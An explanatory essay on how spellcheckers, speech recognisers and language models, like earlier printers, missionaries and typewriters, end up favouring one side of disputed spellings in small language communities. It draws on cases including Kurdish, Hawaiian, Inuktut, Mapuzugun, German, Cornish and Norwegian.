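# When AI Systems Settle Disputed Language Norms in Small Communities

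## What does it mean for software to settle a language dispute?

Central Kurdish has nearly eight million native speakers. Most of its writers use a modified Arabic script, but they disagree on spelling. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (Mohammadamini, Jaff and colleagues, 2026) reports at least four forms of the verb meaning "to use", depending on where the writer leaves spaces, and seven forms of one common suffix, of which the Kurdish Academy of Language recognises two.

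A person typing Kurdish can pick one of the four forms, and a neighbour can pick another. A program that writes Kurdish also has to display one of them, and even if it offers a menu, one form has to be listed first. The form a program produces when the user has not asked for a particular one is its default. Where people disagree, any default favours somebody, even if the developer has never heard of the argument over "to use". A program is an unintended arbiter when its defaults favour one side of a dispute that no one gave it the task of deciding.

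Some of these disputes concern a single letter. Others concern a whole orthography (the script, letters and spelling rules for a language) or which variety, such as a dialect or an existing written standard, everyone should write. Kurdish has both small and large disputes. Global Voices' *Two alphabets, one struggle* (2025) recounts how the Kurdish Wikipedia split into two sites, one for Sorani, the written form of Central Kurdish, in an Arabic-derived alphabet, and one for Kurmanji, the northern variety, in a Latin-derived alphabet.

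### Errors and contested forms

An error is a form that nearly all users of a language would reject, usually including the person who wrote it. A contested form is a spelling, word or construction that part of a community accepts and another part rejects. In August 2026 the University of Duhok, in Iraqi Kurdistan, announced a spelling guide for Kurmanji in Arabic script, meant to end confusion in the region's schools, offices and media. One sentence of the announcement includes both an error and a contested form. It mentions that people spell the verb "to present" as both *pêşkêşkirin* and *pêşkeşkirin*, and that some write *es* for *ez*, "I" (University of Duhok, 2026). The university calls only *es* incorrect. The two spellings of the verb are variants, at least until the guide takes hold, when one of them will presumably become an error too.

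So the letters alone do not show which kind of case it is. Kurdish has two *r* sounds, which the Arabic-based script distinguishes with a small mark. According to *Towards Machine Translation for the Kurdish Language* (2020), only the marked sound occurs at the start of a Sorani word. Yet some orthographies recommend the plain letter there, so a writer who follows one of them has not made a mistake.

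People who build language software often lose this distinction while cleaning their data. *Central Kurdish machine translation* (2021) used a table of nearly 20,000 "common errors" and their corrections to clean its text. Much of what it corrected was wrong by anyone's standard, such as Arabic or Persian characters that look like Kurdish ones on screen but have a different underlying code. Mohammadamini and colleagues went further with their collection of Kurdish subtitles for TED talks. Their table of 11,860 "misspelled" words and corrections changed about 150,000 words, roughly a tenth of the Kurdish in the collection. Some of those must have been slips, but a tenth is a lot for subtitles that had mostly passed an experienced translator's review, and the paper attributes much of the problem to the lack of a fully standardised writing system.

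In *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, Asadpour (2026) objects to resolving contested Kurdish spellings by rule, because this means choosing among communities that have not agreed and that no institution has the authority to rank. That seems right for the contested spellings, but the objection doesn't apply to the stray Arabic characters. The practical difficulty is that the same cleaning process handles both kinds of correction.

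### Norms and standards

A norm is what people in a group expect of one another. Every speech community has norms, written or not. A codified standard is a norm that an institution has set down as a rule and can enforce, for instance by taking marks off an exam. Costa, de Korne and Lane (2017), in *Standardizing Minority Languages*, distinguish similarly between a set of rules that a group accepts and a norm that "a source of power" establishes. But some scholars treat "norm" and "standard" as near synonyms, as Ayres-Bennett and Bellamy point out in *The Cambridge Handbook of Language Standardization*.

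The difference matters because a community's norm can be to tolerate variation. Guernesiais is the Norman language of Guernsey, in the Channel Islands. Lüpke's *Orthography development*, citing earlier research, reports that the bulletin of a Guernesiais association told readers it left spelling to its contributors, and that the word for "young" has appeared in print as *jeuaune*, *jeonne* and *jonne*. A Guernesiais spellchecker that accepted only *jonne* would enforce a rule that no institution had made and that the bulletin had declined to make.

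Spelling is also what such a rule constrains most. Ayres-Bennett and Bellamy call spelling the most regulated part of language, because deviations are easy to spot and correct. Pronunciation and word choice leave more room for variation.

### Haugen's four steps

Explanations of how a norm becomes a standard usually start with the linguist Einar Haugen's *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966), which divides the process into selection, codification, elaboration and acceptance.

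Selection means choosing the form that will serve as the model. In Italy, that form was Tuscan. Piedmontese was also a language by every linguistic test, with a long written tradition, but it came to be regarded as "only" a dialect. Haugen wrote that choosing one variety favours the people who speak it and gives them a head start "in the race for power and position".

Codification fixes the chosen form in rules. The Duhok guide is a recent example. It had a preparatory committee of fourteen, and the provincial government agreed to print 5,000 copies. Elaboration extends the language to new uses. Finnish, for example, was what Haugen calls an unwritten vernacular at the start of the nineteenth century, and it later became suitable for any branch of modern learning.

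Acceptance means that people use the result, and they may not. Lüpke produced a primer for Jalonke, an endangered language of Guinea, and demand was so high that even speakers of the neighbouring language Fula queued for a copy. Yet only Lüpke's two main language consultants ever wrote in its spelling. Jalonke speakers already wrote in Fula, using an Arabic-based script linked to Quranic learning, and the primer gave them no reason to switch.

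Software can carry out selection, usually in a way that Haugen's model, with its committees and elites, left little room for. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in *Dialect, language, nation*, describe a distinction between engineered standardisation, in which a group campaigns for a variety, and circumstantial standardisation, in which a variety wins as a by-product of other events. A default spelling that comes from whatever text a developer could find is a case of circumstantial standardisation.

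Software can also codify a language, in a way. A table of 11,860 replacements is a rule book more exact than most grammars, though hardly any of the people it affects will read it. Software can help with elaboration too, since a translation program can produce thousands of Kurdish sentences about hydrogen. But courts and universities decide whether they work in Kurdish.

Software cannot make people accept a form. Joseph and colleagues recount that Haugen renamed the acceptance step "propagation" and then "implementation", defined as the work of adopting a form and trying to spread it. A phone keyboard can spread a spelling faster than any school inspector could. But as the Jalonke primer showed, people may not accept a form just because it has spread. Acceptance still depends on what writers do when they have a choice.

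### What the programs do

A spellchecker works from a list of words, often with rules for adding endings, and marks any word the user types that is not on the list. To find suggestions, it counts how many letters it would have to insert, delete or swap to turn the word into a similar entry, then ranks the closest candidates by how common they are or how well they fit the sentence. Autocorrect also puts the top candidate into the text without asking. This procedure does not distinguish a typing slip from a rival spelling if neither is on the list.

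Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into written text. Developers train a neural network on recordings paired with transcripts. One part of the network converts short slices of sound into numbers, and another turns the numbers into text piece by piece, favouring at each point the piece that its training makes most probable. However, the sound of a word does not determine its spelling. *Jira* (2021), a description of a Kurdish speech recogniser, explains that the Kurdish word for "heart" contains a short vowel that the Latin script writes and the Arabic-based script leaves out. A speaker who says the word is not choosing between these spellings. The spelling on the screen comes from the transcripts, or from rules that the developers applied to them.

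A language model is a network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To write, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots are language models trained further on sample answers and people's ratings of answers. Many translation programs generate text the same way, with the source sentence as an extra input. These models don't need a list of correct words. The patterns that determine their spelling are spread across a very large set of numbers, which makes their default spellings harder to find and change than a spellchecker's.

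### Four ways of settling a dispute

Marking a contested form as wrong is the mildest of the four things a program can do to it, because the writer can ignore the red line and the word stays on the page. It is also the most explicit judgement of the four. The writer sees the spelling treated as a mistake, and a learner or a nervous writer may well believe that it is one.

Replacement goes further, because the writer's form disappears. A writer may notice an autocorrection and reverse it, but is usually not present during normalisation, the automatic rewriting of varied spellings into one form. The builders of the 2020 Kurdish translation system replaced the plain *r* at the start of words with the marked letter throughout their training text. This changed the spelling of anyone who had followed an orthography that recommends the plain letter, and those writers would have had no occasion to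 find out.

Developers have a decent reason to standardize spelling. When four spellings of a verb become one, that spelling appears four times as often in the training data, and the model learns it better. Mohammadamini and colleagues cut the number of distinct words in their collection from 235,674 to 118,643 and report substantial gains in translation quality. Part of the problem they were solving comes from the scoring. The usual tests compare a program's output with a reference translation and count a different spelling as a mistake, even when a Kurdish reader would find it acceptable.

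Speech recognition settles disputes by transcribing what someone said into a form they might not have written. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) gives an example from Garrusi, a Kurdish variety of the Bijar area in Iran, in a Southern Kurdish enclave surrounded by Central Kurdish. The researcher had transcriptions in Latin letters with marks for Garrusi's particular sounds, but the recogniser, adapted to Central Kurdish, produced Central Kurdish Arabic script. The two transcripts therefore differed in every letter, regardless of whether the program had recognised the words correctly.

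The fourth way is to generate only one form. A translator or chatbot that always writes the verb "to use" as a single word isn't correcting the user's text, so the user sees no red underline and has no earlier version to compare. Someone who already writes the verb differently may notice, but a person who learned to read Kurdish partly from such output would have little indication that another spelling existed.

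### Why small communities are more exposed

English has spelling disputes too, but they do little harm to anyone who uses a spellchecker. A writer who prefers *colour* to *color* changes a setting. Software companies supply both spellings because each has the support of dictionaries, publishers and millions of paying customers.

Small communities mostly lack that backing. "Small" here refers to the amount of text and the number of writers as well as the number of speakers. Central Kurdish has more speakers than Danish, but there is little Kurdish text online, and few people write for a living or can afford to write for free, so each source of text has more weight. A co-founder of the Kurdish Wikimedians User Group told Global Voices that economic conditions make it hard for Kurds to volunteer and that few people have training in Kurdish digital content. One person can therefore have a lot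 of influence. Global Voices' *How Kurdish language divisions hinder access to information* (2023) profiles a volunteer who spent eight years getting Sorani into Google's translation app and translated more than 2.5 million words, phrases and proverbs. That volunteer's spelling habits very likely left some trace.

A norm body could overrule a program. This is an academy, council or representative organisation that a community or state recognises as setting language rules. Small languages may have none, or several that disagree. Touo, in the Solomon Islands, has about 1,800 speakers and two orthographies, one associated with Seventh Day Adventists and the other with churches of Methodist descent, and Lüpke reports that neither side would accept a compromise. Inuit in Canada had nine writing systems when their national organisation, Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), adopted a unified one for use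 alongside them (ITK 2019). A developer who wants to follow the official spelling may find that there isn't one, or that following it means taking a side.

Last, there is often only one tool. The 2021 translation project, the TED subtitle project and the Kurdish speech release that Asadpour reviewed all passed their text through the same normalising program, AsoSoft, so all three could inherit its makers' decision on any contested letter. Asadpour argues that when a language has only one working system, that system becomes the reference point for lack of an alternative, and that developers then build on it and can compare later systems only with its results. Someone who suspects that a program has an English pronunciation wrong can check a dictionary, but Asadpour finds no comparable reference for Central Kurdish. This argument describes a risk, and the review did not measure whether Kurdish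 speakers or writers have changed what they do.

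## How did printers, missionaries and typewriter makers end up deciding spelling?

In 1476 England also had only one tool for a new way of producing text, a printing press owned by William Caxton, a merchant who had learned to print in the Low Countries. He soon had a problem that the makers of Kurdish software would recognise.

In the preface to a translation he printed in 1490, William Caxton told a story about some merchants whose ship was waiting in the Thames for a wind. They went ashore, and one of them, called Sheffield, asked a woman for *egges*. She answered that she spoke no French, which annoyed Sheffield because he didn't speak it either. Then another merchant asked for *eyren*, and she understood. Both words were English, but *egges* had come from Norse and was used mainly in the north, while *eyren* was the older southern word. Caxton asked which of the two a man should write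 nowadays, and complained that it was hard to please everyone.

A scribe copying a book for one customer could use that customer's word for "egg", but a printer sold copies of the same page to buyers from different counties, so they all got the same word.

### How much did Caxton decide?

Standardisation was already well under way when Caxton set up shop, as Shute (2016) points out in *Pressed for Space*, though he often gets the credit for fixing English spelling. Shute quotes a scholar who thought Caxton might have influenced the direction of the language "more than any other man". Clerks in the royal administration had been moving towards a shared written English, which historians call Chancery Standard, and Caxton mostly followed them. Fisher, quoted by the language-history blog hellog (2018), found that Caxton used the clerks' favourite forms 86 percent of the time and called him "a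 transmitter rather than an innovator". Caxton also passed on the clerks' inconsistencies, which Fisher blames for much of the irregularity of modern English spelling. Görlach, quoted by Hotta (2010), was harsher and called the spelling of early printed books a backward step from the clerks' conventions.

Shute's comparison of Caxton's two editions of the *Canterbury Tales* casts doubt on a technical explanation for some of the variation in spelling. A printer had to fill every line of type exactly, because loose letters fell out or stuck to the ink. Scholars long supposed that compositors, the workers who set the type, changed spellings to make lines fit, for instance by setting *do* instead of *doe* when a line was too long. If so, they would have changed more spellings in the prose tales, which run to both margins, than in the verse, which stops well short of the right-hand one. But the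 verse had more changes, about 149 per thousand words against 112 in the prose.

The compositor added abbreviations, such as an ampersand for *and*, twice as often in the prose as in the verse. So he was using abbreviations, spaces and broken words to fit his lines, and changing spellings mostly out of habit. Over 40 percent of his changes replaced *i* with *y*, in verse and prose alike. The test covers only this man and a compositor who worked for another early printer, Richard Pynson, so other compositors may still have changed spellings to fit lines. But it gives us reason not to assume that a machine's limits explain a spelling just because they could.

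Printers seem to have had more influence after Caxton, who died in 1491. Condorelli (2022), in *Standardising English Spelling*, concludes that printing was the primary agent in shaping and spreading a standard during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Even then, Condorelli does not think the press changed spelling on its own, since it carried over and organised features of handwritten books. A rival account, quoted in hellog (2013), gives printers only an indirect role. It credits the schoolmasters and orthoepists (writers on correct pronunciation) of the early seventeenth century, because practically all the spelling reforms they urged caught on.

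These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because even the second describes printers dropping some variants to reduce the number of different pieces of type they needed, and updating old spellings in reprints. A very few publishing houses also had a royal privilege to issue certain schoolbooks, which let them put a spelling in front of far more children than a schoolmaster could by recommending it.

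*Eyren* fell out of use, as far as anyone knows without a decree, and no one is campaigning to bring it back.

### Five letters voted out of Hawaiian

The Hawaiian alphabet, by contrast, came out of a vote. American Protestant missionaries landed in Hawaiʻi in March 1820 and needed Hawaiians to be able to read scripture in Hawaiian. According to *Reading between the Lines* (Schütz 2017), they printed their first primer, *The Alphabet*, in January 1822, before they understood the sounds of the language. The sixteen-page primer used five vowels and twelve consonants for Hawaiian words and listed four more consonants for foreign words, which is why some accounts count 21 letters rather than 17.

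Several of the twelve consonants turned out to be interchangeable. A Hawaiian could say the word for "eye" as *maka* or *mata*, and "three" as *kolu* or *tolu*. The same was true of *p* and *b*, of *w* and *v*, and of *l*, *r* and *d*. Swapping sounds within a group never changed a word's meaning. Linguists call a sound that does change meaning a phoneme, so *k* and *t* were one phoneme in Hawaiian. Similarly, English speakers pronounce the *t* in *water* in several ways but spell it the same.

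Readers could cope with the extra letters, because they could say a word aloud and recognise it. Writers had a harder time, because they had to memorise which letter each word took. In the primer, *akua*, "god", was spelled with a *k*, and *motu*, "island", with a *t*. Even the missionaries weren't consistent, and one table in the primer has the same word as both *lei* and *rei*.

After repeatedly consulting Hawaiian speakers, the missionaries voted in 1826 to keep *k*, *l*, *p* and *w* and to drop *t*, *r*, *d*, *b* and *v*. The history website Images of Old Hawaiʻi dates the decision to 14 July. *Aroha* became *aloha* and *tabu* became *kapu*, although the dropped letters survived in some borrowed words. One missionary wrote two years later that a fourteen-year-old boy of ordinary intelligence could master the new spelling in a month.

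The reasoning is hard to fault, but the vote made one of two acceptable pronunciations look like the real one. Schütz replies that the missionaries never meant to change how anyone spoke, and that people on the island of Niʻihau still use *t*, even though their Bible has had *k* since the 1830s. This shows that a sound can survive a spelling that ignores it, but it is weaker evidence about people who learn Hawaiian in a classroom, mostly from books, and may never hear a *t* unless a teacher mentions it.

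### The consonant nobody wrote

The same alphabet left out a sound that does change meaning, the glottal stop, which is the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". In Hawaiian it is a full consonant, now written with the ʻokina. Schütz gives several reasons why the missionaries missed it. None of the languages they knew used it to tell words apart, so they had no letter for it, and English speakers find it very hard to hear at the start of a word. They could hear it between two vowels, but some took it for just a gap that kept the vowels from running together.

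A lack of suitable type was also part of the problem, though it is hard to tell how much. The American Antiquarian Society's *The Alphabet* presumes that the mission had no suitable type for the ʻokina, and adds that when people in Hawaiʻi wrote to ask for some, they received the wrong size. Schütz reports that the mission board in Boston never honoured requests for special type, and uses this mainly to explain why the mission's books had no marks for long vowels. A shortage of type can't be the only reason the missionaries failed to mark the glottal stop consistently, because they had a usable mark but did not know what they were hearing. The 1822 primer has an apostrophe in exactly the right place in *iaʻu*, "to me", but it also has apostrophes in other words, where they served a different purpose.

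Without marks for the glottal stop and long vowels, *aa* in written Hawaiian could mean a root, a dare, lava or a stutter. A fluent reader could usually tell which from the sentence. But William H. Wilson points out in *Developing a Standardized Hawaiian Orthography* that no one can guess how certain rare words and names in old documents were pronounced, and that some of these pronunciations are now lost for good.

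People have since put both marks back. The linguist Samuel Elbert recorded them systematically in the dictionary he wrote with Mary Kawena Pukui, first published in 1957. In 1978 a committee of Hawaiian-language teachers agreed on spelling guidelines for classrooms, and the state made Hawaiian an official language. Honolulu required the marks on new street signs from July 1979. The newspapers were slower, and Wilson noticed that they printed the kahakō, the bar over a long vowel, in the title of the novel *Shōgun* but not in *Hōkūleʻa*, the name of a famous Hawaiian voyaging canoe.

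Some native speakers complained that the ʻokina broke up words so that they no longer recognised them, according to a colleague whom Schütz quotes. They had learned to read without it, so the more accurate spelling looked strange to them. Schütz expects the objection to fade within a generation, as complaints about decimal currency did.

The five dropped letters also have an advocate in Kalaniakea Wilson, a Hawaiian immersion school teacher profiled in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *A teacher's mission to recover the forgotten letters*. He remembers hearing those sounds when his grandmother read the Bible aloud, and he wants to build a curriculum around what he calls Christian Hawaiian Language. In 2023 the national synod of the United Church of Christ approved his resolution calling on the church to fund a revitalisation programme. The resolution is a start, though still far from a change in the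 standard alphabet. The missionaries who held the vote were Congregationalists, and the United Church of Christ is the main successor to their churches.

### A column that did not fit the typeball

Inuit in Canada have many writing systems largely because different missionaries reached different parts of the Arctic. According to the timeline in Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's *Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait and Translation* (2025), Moravians introduced Roman letters in Labrador in the 1790s. In the 1850s two Anglicans, John Horden and Edwin Watkins, adapted a Cree script for Inuktut. From the 1870s another Anglican, Edmund Peck, published biblical texts in it in Nunavik (northern Quebec) and on the eastern side of what is now Nunavut. Missionaries also brought Roman letters to the western Arctic. Inuit also learned these systems from one another and adapted them.

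In syllabics, the script that came from Cree, most characters stand for a consonant and a vowel together. The shape shows the consonant and the direction it faces shows the vowel, so ᐱ is *pi*, ᐳ is *pu* and ᐸ is *pa*. A chart of the script has a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. The Nunavik chart used to have a fourth column, for *ai*, with characters such as ᐯ for *pai*.

That column disappeared in the 1970s. ITK attributes this to the IBM Selectric, an office typewriter that printed from a small ball with the characters moulded onto its surface. The full chart would not fit on the ball. Writers could still spell every word, because they could put two characters together and write *pai* as ᐸᐃ. But they lost a set of characters they had learned as children, and a slightly shorter way of writing.

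The typewriter may not have been the only reason for dropping the *ai* column, because the 1970s also brought a deliberate spelling reform. In 1976 the Inuit Cultural Institute introduced a standard with matching syllabic and Roman versions, and the national Inuit organisation ratified it. According to Bell, in *National Inuit org approves new unified writing system*, the standard was meant to represent the sounds of any dialect, and most of what is now Nunavut adopted it. Inuktut has three basic vowels, *a*, *i* and *u*, so a three-column chart would have matched the Roman version. That could have been a reason to drop the *ai* column even if the typeball had been bigger. ITK's timeline lists the removal and the reform as separate events and does not connect them. The safest reading is that the typewriter was the stated reason, and that the reform made the loss easier to accept, or perhaps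 easier to justify.

The column returned to Nunavik in 2001 according to the 2025 guide, or in 2000 according to Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami's project page, *Inuktut Qaliujaaqpait*. By then the Selectric was obsolete and a computer font could hold the whole chart. Fonts also made it possible to add characters, and in 2009 the Kitikmeot region of Nunavut introduced new ones for sounds of the Natsilik dialect that the old script could not represent.

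Equipment still influences how Inuit write. One selling point of the unified Roman orthography that ITK adopted in 2019 is that it works on existing keyboards without special fonts. This time, though, Inuit language specialists weighed that advantage over eight years, and ITK does not expect anyone to give up syllabics. Some readers of Bell's article were still unhappy. One asked why *ai*, *pai* and *tai* had been removed and said that no one had consulted the communities that use them, though another was pleased that young people who had never learned syllabics would be able to read Inuktitut. A few online comments are not a survey, but they suggest that the removal of the *ai* column still annoys some people more than forty years later.

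### Windows in Mapuzugun

For the Mapuche of southern Chile, Microsoft used an alphabet that the state had already approved, and that choice was a large part of the complaint.

In 2003 the council of CONADI, Chile's national agency for indigenous development, adopted Azümchefe as the single alphabet for the Mapuche language. That same year, according to Zapata's *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario* (2006), Bill Gates signed the agreement with the Chilean government that led to a Mapuche version of Windows. The education ministry, CONADI and a regional university, the Universidad de La Frontera, worked on that version. But Mapuche writers had been arguing over alphabets for years, and supporters of at least two others, Ranguileo and Wirilzugungue, disliked CONADI's choice. Even the language's name is disputed, with Mapudungun and Mapuzugun among the options.

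On 12 August 2005 a group of traditional Mapuche authorities met and wrote to Gates. The Mapuche Documentation Center's *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005) has the full text, with seven signatories, most of them *lonko*, or community heads. They argued that the language was part of their collective heritage and that only the Mapuche had the right to manage it. They quoted a United Nations report that includes restoring their "own languages and orthographies" among indigenous peoples' rights and requires their free and informed consent to agreements about their heritage. They wrote that no one had sought that consent. They objected to unifying the language's spelling and pronunciation through Azümchefe, and to the prospect of individuals and multinationals acquiring intellectual property rights in it. They also doubted that ordinary communities, which had few computers, would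 benefit.

The letter called the agreement a sign of good will and offered Gates a dialogue. The news site OhmyNews reported that he did not reply, and that the Mapuche leader Aucan Huilcaman then took the matter to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and to the Chilean courts. Microsoft presented the finished version on 30 October 2006. On 23 November the appeals court in Temuco agreed to hear the case against Microsoft and the education ministry. Coverage seems to stop there, and it is unclear how the case ended.

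The project's defenders had a reasonable case. José Calfuqueo, who headed CONADI's culture and education department, told Zapata that the project would help revitalise the language and bring it into global digital culture. Microsoft said a large team of linguists, Mapuche speakers and native transcribers was working through 150,000 terms. A company trying to respect local norms could also point out that it had followed the official alphabet, which is what people usually ask software companies to do.

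These points mostly don't address the letter's complaint. The signatories accepted that the software might be useful, but they denied that the state could consent on their behalf, and hiring Mapuche translators does not settle that. But it was not clear that seven signatories could speak for every Mapuche either, and a developer who had written to them first would still have needed a way to choose between the alphabets. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco who taught in its intercultural education programme, made a narrower criticism that did not depend on who could speak for the Mapuche. He called CONADI's decision hasty and said that Azümchefe did not represent the real sounds of the language.

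Windows did not settle the alphabet question. More than a decade after the agreement, the Mapuche linguist Elisa Loncon Antileo (2017) reported in *Mapuzugun mapuce rakizuwam mew* that there was still no consensus on an alphabet, and she argued for unification. She wrote the article in the Ranguileo alphabet, which is why its title has *mapuce* where most readers would expect *mapuche*.

### Accidents, decisions and reversals

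Only the missionaries clearly set out to decide how people should spell and then did so themselves. CONADI also made a deliberate choice, which Microsoft adopted and spread further than any government circular would have. The loss of the *ai* column was partly a side effect, since the typewriter ball was too small and somebody had to choose which characters to leave off. In early English printing, much of the spelling readers saw depended on the habits of whichever compositor set the page.

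However, an unplanned omission can do more damage than a deliberate choice. The missionaries argued about *k* and *t* for four years, asked Hawaiians, and arrived at a spelling that most people have accepted. They never made a comparable decision about the glottal stop, and omitting it lost more information because words that speakers distinguished were spelled the same. Nobody defended the glottal stop at the time because hardly anyone involved in the printing understood that it was a consonant. Software developers could easily repeat this mistake by consulting carefully about the dispute they have heard of, then losing something else in a step they regard as technical.

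The *ai* column and the ʻokina both came back. In each case, some people still used or pronounced what the standard had dropped, so nobody had to reconstruct it, and the technical obstacle had disappeared or become easy to remove. But better equipment was not enough by itself. Honolulu's newspapers could print a kahakō in a Japanese title before they started printing one in Hawaiian names, and it took a dictionary, teachers and a city ordinance to make the marks ordinary.

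Mapuche writers needed no reversal because they never had to give up their own alphabets. Anyone who disliked the Azümchefe alphabet could keep using Windows in Spanish instead of the new version. By contrast, a Nunavik typist whose only machine lacked ᐯ could not type that character.

The dropped Hawaiian consonants are the hardest to restore. A reader who knows the modern alphabet can convert a book from before 1826 by replacing every *b* with *p*, every *r* with *l* and so on. No rule works in reverse, because a modern *l* may once have been an *l*, an *r* or a *d*. Normalising software creates the same problem if its developers throw away the original text. The mission press left a record of at least 194,000 copies of books and pamphlets in the old spelling, but they show what Americans thought they heard, and their spellings don't always agree. Anyone who wants to bring back the *r*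 will have to decide which words should have it, including whether to write *lei* or *rei*.

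## What makes an official standard accepted or rejected?

The Chilean state and Microsoft backed Azümchefe, but Mapuche writers still could not agree to use it. A government can choose a spelling and print it in schoolbooks, but getting adults to write it is much harder, even for large, rich states. In Germany, for example, a court had to work out exactly who had to follow the official spelling.

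### Whom the German rules bound

*Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 14. Juli 1998* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1998), the German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on what was then the latest spelling reform, recounts the reformers' poor record. In 1876 a conference in Berlin proposed dropping most of the letters that mark long vowels, but resistance was so strong that the authorities never carried out the plan. In 1958 a panel proposed writing most nouns with a small first letter, and that failed too. In 1988 linguists proposed *Keiser* for *Kaiser*, "emperor", and *Bot* for *Boot*, "boat", and the outcry led the reformers to drop the most unpopular changes. The conference that did succeed, in 1901, avoided the difficult questions and mostly just replaced *th* with *t* in German words and *c* with *k* or *z* in common borrowed ones.

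The reform of 1996 was also modest. *Fluß* ("river") became *Fluss*, and *Stengel* ("stalk") became *Stängel* to match the related word *Stange* ("pole"). The education ministers said the reform affected 0.5 percent of the vocabulary, not counting the changes to *ß*, and nobody seriously disputed the figure in court. Citizens' groups still campaigned against the new rules, and two parents in the state of Schleswig-Holstein complained to the court about the plan to teach them at their children's school.

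The court unanimously rejected their complaint on 14 July 1998. It held that the state may regulate spelling for schools, and that this reform didn't violate the rights of parents or pupils. But it held that the new rules were legally binding only in schools. Even there, teachers would mark the old spellings as outdated rather than wrong until 31 July 2005, so a pupil who wrote *Fluß* would lose no marks before then. The court said that everyone outside the schools remained free to write as before, and that publishers, news agencies and makers of spellchecking programs could decide for themselves whether converting their products was worth the money.

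Separate decrees gave civil servants less freedom at work. According to the federal government's report on the reform, *Bericht zur Neuregelung der deutschen Rechtschreibung* (Bundesregierung, 1999), 14 of the 16 states had issued decrees for official correspondence by January 1999, though some let staff decide whether to use the new spelling. The legal position evidently still puzzles people, since two decades later the state parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate was dealing with questions about who monitors compliance with the spelling rules and what sanctions there are (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 2020).

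In practice, people had less choice than the law gave them. In September 1998 the voters of Schleswig-Holstein decided in a referendum that their schools should go back to teaching the old spelling. But publishers had already converted the schoolbooks to the new spelling, so teachers would have to teach the old one largely from those books. The state planned to accept both spellings.

Something similar happened to the press. The main German-language news agencies decided in December 1997 to ignore the reform for the time being, but later changed their minds. Newspapers and magazines followed, including critics of the reform such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The political monthly *Blätter* reminded its readers that two spellings of German had coexisted since 1 August 1999 and that neither was wrong. No law required the newspapers to switch, but a paper that kept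 the old spelling would presumably have had to convert every agency report it printed.

### How fast an academy can change a spelling

Amato and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018), measured how printed language responds to official rulings. In about five million digitised texts published between 1800 and 2008, they counted uses of 23 Spanish words whose spelling the Royal Spanish Academy had changed. For comparison, they tracked 1,571 Spanish verbs with two equivalent forms of the imperfect subjunctive, such as *hablara* and *hablase*, where no authority had chosen between the forms.

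When a formal institution drove the change, writers quickly dropped the old form for the new one. Without a ruling, a change may never finish. Spanish speakers, for example, still use both *hablara* and *hablase*.

The result is less encouraging for norm bodies than it looks. The texts are mostly published books, which editors correct, so a rapid change in print may reflect a few hundred publishers rather than millions of writers. The study also used forms that were known to have changed, so it cannot show how often people ignore an academy's rules. Finally, the Spanish academy regulates a language that whole countries use in their schools and courts, while a committee for a small language usually has no such support.

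### Four official ways to write Cornish

Parents in Cornwall had stopped passing Cornish on to their children by the late eighteenth century. Several hundred people now speak a revived form. They have no native speakers to consult, so they have to decide which past speakers to imitate.

*Orthographies and ideologies in revived Cornish* (Davies-Deacon, 2016) describes the main camps in the dispute over Cornish spelling. Robert Morton Nance's Unified Cornish, from 1929, took its spellings from medieval texts. In the 1980s Ken George worked out how medieval Cornish had probably sounded and devised a more regular spelling for those sounds. The Cornish Language Board adopted it in 1987, and it became known as Kernewek Kemmyn, "Common Cornish". Richard Gendall preferred the Cornish of the last traditional speakers, which has a more English-looking spelling. Each camp said its version was the authentic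 one. The argument became personal, and supporters of Kernewek Kemmyn accused one critic of "phonological piffle".

The prospect of official support forced a compromise. The British government agreed in 2003 to include Cornish in a European charter for minority languages, and the local authorities then needed a spelling for road signs and schools. A new body, the Cornish Language Partnership, asked for proposals, and the rival groups mostly proposed their own spellings. A committee representing these groups, with a Norwegian linguist as arbiter, negotiated the Standard Written Form in 2008. The committee rejected the name *Single* Written Form, which some people had been using, because the older spellings would stay in use.

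The official Cornish standard allows four ways to write a passage, because it gives writers two choices. They can follow medieval Cornish or the later language, for example by spelling "head" as *penn* or *pedn*. They can also use some traditional letters, such as *wh* instead of *hw*.

None of the camps was satisfied. The Language Board said it was "profoundly disappointed" and went on publishing in Kernewek Kemmyn. Another group congratulated the Partnership and, in the same statement, proposed an adapted version for immediate use.

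By 2016 the compromise had served its limited purpose. Cornwall Council used it, and it was appearing on street signs. The insults had mostly stopped, although Davies-Deacon gives much of the credit to the Partnership, which made the rivals work together. But most textbook writers still felt they had to explain which spelling they were using and why. Davies-Deacon takes this as a sign that no standard has won, because writers don't need to explain a spelling that people really accept. This test is useful and easy to apply to other languages.

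The optional forms fared worse than the compromise itself. People who preferred the later forms had won them formal equal status but could hardly find them anywhere. The Partnership said early on that it couldn't produce two versions of every document. All the textbooks then available in the new spelling used the medieval variants, so none taught the later form *pedn*. The Partnership's online translation service let people request any of four older spellings, but not choose between the medieval and later variants of the new one.

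Breton, the closest relative of Cornish, passes the textbook test much more often. Its dominant spelling, ZH, is named after a pair of letters that speakers of three dialects pronounce as *z* and speakers of the fourth as *h*, so they can all spell a word the same way despite pronouncing it differently. Breton organisations adopted ZH in 1941, under German occupation, and some writers later refused to use it for that reason. But a committee of parents and teachers chose it for Breton-language schools, school-leaving exams use it, and many books now use it without stating which spelling they use.

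### Norway's optional forms

Norway has two official written standards for one language. Bokmål grew out of the Danish that Norwegians wrote when Denmark ruled the country. Nynorsk is based on the rural dialects that the linguist Ivar Aasen recorded in the nineteenth century. Most people write Bokmål. For much of the twentieth century the state hoped to merge the two, and it formally gave up in 2002.

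Each standard also has optional forms. "The book" can be *boka* or *boken* in Bokmål, and "we" can be *vi* or *me* in Nynorsk. A Norwegian can therefore write fairly close to their own dialect without making a mistake. But schools need books in both standards, and anyone who makes a Norwegian spellchecker or chatbot has to decide which of several correct forms it should produce.

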